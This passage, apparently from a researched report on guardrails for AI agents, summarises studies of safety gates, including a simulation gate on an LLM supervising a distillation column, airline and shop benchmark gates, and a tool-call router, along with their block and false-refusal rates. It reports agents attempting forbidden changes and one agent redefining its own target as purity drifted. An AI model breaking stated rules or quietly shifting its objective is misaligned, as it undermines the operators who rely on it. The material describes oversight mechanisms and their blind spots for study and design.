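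In the medical test, part of the gain from checks may depend on the choice of baseline. Agents with eight specialised tools completed 59% of tasks without checks and 67% with them. But agents with the benchmark's original two general-purpose tools completed 64%, and the 67% was not significantly better than that.

### Containing a mistake or removing its cause

In the airline and medical tests, agents broke rules that were already in their prompts. Rosenthal (2026), in *Safety-Gated Agentic Supervisory Control on a Coupled Distillation Benchmark*, studied a case in which the prompt itself contributed to the problem. The agent supervises a simulated distillation column, which separates a mixture of two liquids. Every five minutes, it sets purity targets for the products at the top and bottom, and a conventional controller adjusts the flows to reach them.

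A gate stands between the agent and the controller and handles each new pair of targets in these steps:

1. It copies the current state of the simulated column.
2. It runs the copy 30 minutes into the future with the proposed targets.
3. It checks nine limits on purity, liquid levels and flows.
4. If the copy breaks a limit, the gate rejects the proposal and keeps the last targets it accepted.

When Rosenthal increased the flow of liquid into the column by 20%, the purity of the products drifted from the required values. In six of ten runs without the gate, the agent treated the drifted purity as its new target. The column then drifted further, and the agent changed its target again. The prompt included an instruction to minimise the error but didn't define the error as the distance from the original specification.

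Rosenthal tested the gate with the original prompt and, in a separate experiment, tested one added clarifying instruction without the gate. The table shows the median error, which is the products' total deviation from specification over an hour.

| | Original prompt | Clearer prompt |
|---|---|---|
| No gate | 6.40 | 0.126 |
| Gate | 0.486 | Not reported |

The gate cut the median error by 92%. The clearer prompt cut it by 98% and stopped the drift in all ten runs. Results were similar under a second operating condition, where the median error fell from 2.41 to 0.514 with the gate and to 0.100 with the clearer prompt. Drift occurred there in five of ten runs with the original prompt and in none with the clearer one.

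The gate can't remove the cause because the agent's early mistakes are small. Each new target looks safe for the next 30 minutes, so the gate accepts it. By the time a proposal would break a limit, the last accepted target is already wrong, and the gate holds the column at that target. The shop would have the same problem if its limit applied to each refund separately instead of to the running total.

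This doesn't mean the clearer prompt can replace the gate. Ten runs without the failure are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 26%, at 95% confidence, and Rosenthal tested the prompt with only one language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The prompt also doesn't limit what happens if the agent makes some other mistake. Using both seems sensible, since the prompt should make bad proposals rarer and the gate should limit the damage from the rest. But without results for the combination, nobody knows how much the gate would add to the clearer prompt.

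### What blocking costs

Rosenthal's gate also blocked a lot of legitimate work. It made 590 rejections in 250 runs, and 534 of them came from one design mistake. The specification required a top product of exactly 99% purity, which was also the gate's upper limit. In normal operation, the controller settled up to 0.063 percentage points above the target, and the gate treated this as a violation. In one operating condition, the gate rejected the correct target at the first step of all 50 runs. Every run ended there because the gate had no earlier target to fall back on.

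The rejections had three kinds of effect:

| Effect | Rejections |
|---|---|
| Replaced a wrong proposal with the correct target | 318 |
| Replaced the correct target with itself | 221 |
| Ended the run | 51 |

Only 56 rejections had any other trigger, so at least 263 of the 318 useful corrections came from the misplaced limit. These corrections were useful because the agent's proposals were often worse than leaving the target alone. When Rosenthal reduced the flow into the column by 20% under normal conditions, the gate rejected 11 of the agent's 12 proposals in every run, and the median error was 0.061 instead of 0.198. A good result with a gate can therefore mean that the gate blocked most of what the agent proposed. Rosenthal suggests moving the target slightly inside the limit but hasn't tested this.

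Wrong refusals were also common in the airline test. Of the 320 refusals by the five gates, 63 (20%) blocked a change that the reference solution makes. The baggage gate made 40 of these mistakes and was right only twice. A company that looked only at the rise in overall success would miss this, because gains elsewhere outweighed the losses. With GPT-5.2, results got worse on three tasks in which gates refused something.

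A correct refusal can also leave the customer without help. In one airline task, the same gate repeatedly stopped GPT-4o-mini from making a forbidden change, but the agent never found the permitted solution and failed all five runs. The shop should therefore count requests that end without a resolution, as well as permitted refunds that its guardrails refuse.

When the tools already enforce the rules, extra gates have drawbacks but no benefit. In the shop tasks of τ²-Bench, agents completed 40 of 64 runs without extra gates and 37 of 64 with them. The difference could be due to chance, but a programming error in one gate made it reject corrected requests that the tool would have accepted.

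AgentWarden's router shows that a small test can give a misleading false-positive rate. Sidik and Rokach first reported a rate of 0%, from a test with only 11 cases. In a later batch of 500 tasks, the router blocked 117 of 447 tool calls, and about 22 of those were harmless attempts to write files. Even if all 330 calls it allowed were harmless, the false-positive rate was at least 22/352, or about 6%. The small language model that made these mistakes was trained on 273 examples, about 95% of which were calls to block.

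For a guardrail in everyday use, the best comparison here is Claude Code's auto mode, which wrongly blocks 0.4% of acceptable calls. This rate isn't directly comparable to the airline gates' 20%, which is the share of their refusals that were wrong. Most of auto mode's blocks would be wrong if dangerous calls were rare, whereas the airline agents attempted many forbidden changes, so most of the gates' refusals were correct.

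If a new model followed the shop's rules better, a larger share of the judge's refusals would be mistakes, because precision falls as violations become rarer. The limit check doesn't have this problem with the $100 cap, as long as its code and records are correct.
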